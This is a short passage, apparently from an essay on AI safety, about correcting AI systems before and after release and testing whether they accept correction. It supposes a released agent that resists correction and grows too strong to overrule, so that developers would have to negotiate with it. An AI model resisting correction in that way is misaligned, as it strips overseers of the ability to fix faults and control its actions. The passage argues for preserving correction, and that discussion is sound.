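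Correcting a system before release also depends on whether its developer is willing to withhold it, which means giving up revenue and perhaps losing ground to rivals. A corrigible model would let the developer fix many faults after release, so correction before and after release work best together. Developers can use the control they have now to test whether a system accepts correction, and retrain it if it doesn't. If they release an agent that resists correction and it becomes too strong to overrule, they will have to negotiate with it, and it may not need anything they can offer.
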